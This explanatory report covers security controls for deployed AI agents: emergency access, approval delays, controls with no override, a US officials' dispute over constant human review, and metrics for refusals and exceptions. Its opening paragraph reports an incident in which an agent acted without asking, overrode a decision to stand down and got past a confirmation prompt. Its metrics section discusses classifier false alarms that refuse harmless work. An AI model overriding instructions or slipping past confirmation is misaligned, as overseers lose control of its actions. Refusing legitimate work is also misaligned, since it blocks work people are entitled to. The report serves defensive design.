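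The agent must not be able to grant itself emergency ("break-glass") access. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) analyses an incident in which an agent acted despite an instruction to ask first, overrode an earlier decision to stand down and got past a confirmation prompt. It recommends that such prompts require an approval token from outside the agent, so that the agent can't answer for the user, and that refusals persist as enforced rules.

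### Answering legitimate requests quickly

People have less reason to use emergency access or a colleague's login if the normal way of getting access is fast. OpenAI similarly argued in December 2025 that people bypass defences that are slow or noisy, so it accepted that its automatic code reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

An organisation can find many unnecessary delays in its own logs. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a business system that needlessly escalated 23 of 1,247 write actions over four weeks, about one every working day. In one case, it escalated an operations manager's query about stock across several brands because nobody had given her new role permission to make it. The organisation corrected the role, so the same query would no longer need an exception.

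OpenAI similarly advises users who get too many reviews to adjust what the sandbox allows before making the reviewer approve more requests. Users can allow a particular scratch folder, or add a rule for `cargo test` rather than a broad one for all of Python. As the malicious-package example showed, even a narrow command can run harmful code, so the sandbox should still apply to it where possible.

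Faster approvals have to come from better rules or more staff, because an administrator who speeds up by approving everything removes the control along with the delay.

### When a control should be impossible to bypass

A control is a good candidate for having no override when the harm it prevents would be severe and irreversible and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to cause it. Deleting every backup is one such harm. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend unchangeable backups in storage that an agent's credentials can't reach. Workers lose almost nothing, since they hardly ever need an agent to delete every backup.

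Developers need new websites all the time, and a rule written in advance can't distinguish the useful ones from the dangerous ones. Blocking every unfamiliar site would prevent some data theft, but allowing quick exceptions for individual sites is probably safer.

A control can also be impossible for the agent to bypass but still let a person override it, which covers many of the difficult cases. For example, the agent might have no credential for the live database, while the on-call engineer can issue one that expires after half an hour. A hijacked agent can't grant itself access, and the engineer can grant it without waiting for a meeting.

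Removing a person's last override can lead her to move her work to an unapproved tool. In the earlier calculation, if that tool doubles the unprotected harm, the strict control does worse than the lenient one once 4.5 per cent of the potential harm has moved to it. Help Net Security cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Those organisations may have had weaker security in general, so the AI tools didn't necessarily cause the difference.

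An organisation that sets an absolute limit needs to offer another way to do any legitimate work the limit blocks. For example, if it bans agents from accessing customer records, it could provide realistic invented records for testing.

### The dispute over constant human review

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about how much of an AI agent's work a person should supervise. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be "in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back.

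A rough calculation supports Rojas if "in the loop" means approving each action. Suppose an agency runs 100 agents that each make 1,000 tool calls a day. At 15 seconds a call, reviewing them all would take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing 1 per cent would take just over four hours. Reviewing every call might not add much more protection, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study refused.

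But a report after the event can't undo a leak of law enforcement records, which Phogat also raised as a concern. A border agency may reasonably want a person to approve anything that sends such records outside its network, even if that is slow. The two positions are compatible if Phogat means that a person should decide the serious cases and be able to intervene in the rest, but it isn't clear from MeriTalk's account whether he does. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet added that whoever is responsible for an agent needs a way to stop it, which applies under either approach.

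### What an organisation should measure

An organisation can't tell from the settings alone whether its controls are tolerable. OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often Auto-review refuses, how much delay it adds and how often users override it. Those are a good start, and four kinds of measure seem worth collecting for any agent.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
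|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The share of requests refused, and how many of a sample were legitimate | Refusals may fall because people have stopped using the tool |
| Delays | The typical wait for an answer and the longest waits | People who gave up may not appear |
| Exceptions | How many exist, how much they allow, and when someone last used each | One broad exception can matter more than 50 narrow ones |
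| Disabled controls | Which controls are off, for how long, and what the agent could reach meanwhile | A share of sessions may not match the share of potential harm |

The share of sessions that include a refusal doesn't show how many refusals were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of auto mode sessions at the payroll company Gusto included one, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Finding out how many of Gusto's refusals were correct would require examining a sample of them.

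The four measures don't show how many dangerous requests get through. To estimate that, an organisation can plant harmless requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the reviewer or classifier stops. It would need about 220 of them to measure a miss rate near 17 per cent to within five percentage points. If it tests people this way, it should probably tell them in advance that tests will occur, and spread the tests out so that they don't add to approval fatigue.

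Work that has moved to unapproved tools is the hardest to count. Network logs will show some of it. An organisation could also ask staff which tasks the approved agent wouldn't let them finish and what they did instead, and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. It would be sensible to start with any team whose requests the agent refuses far less often just after a new restriction.
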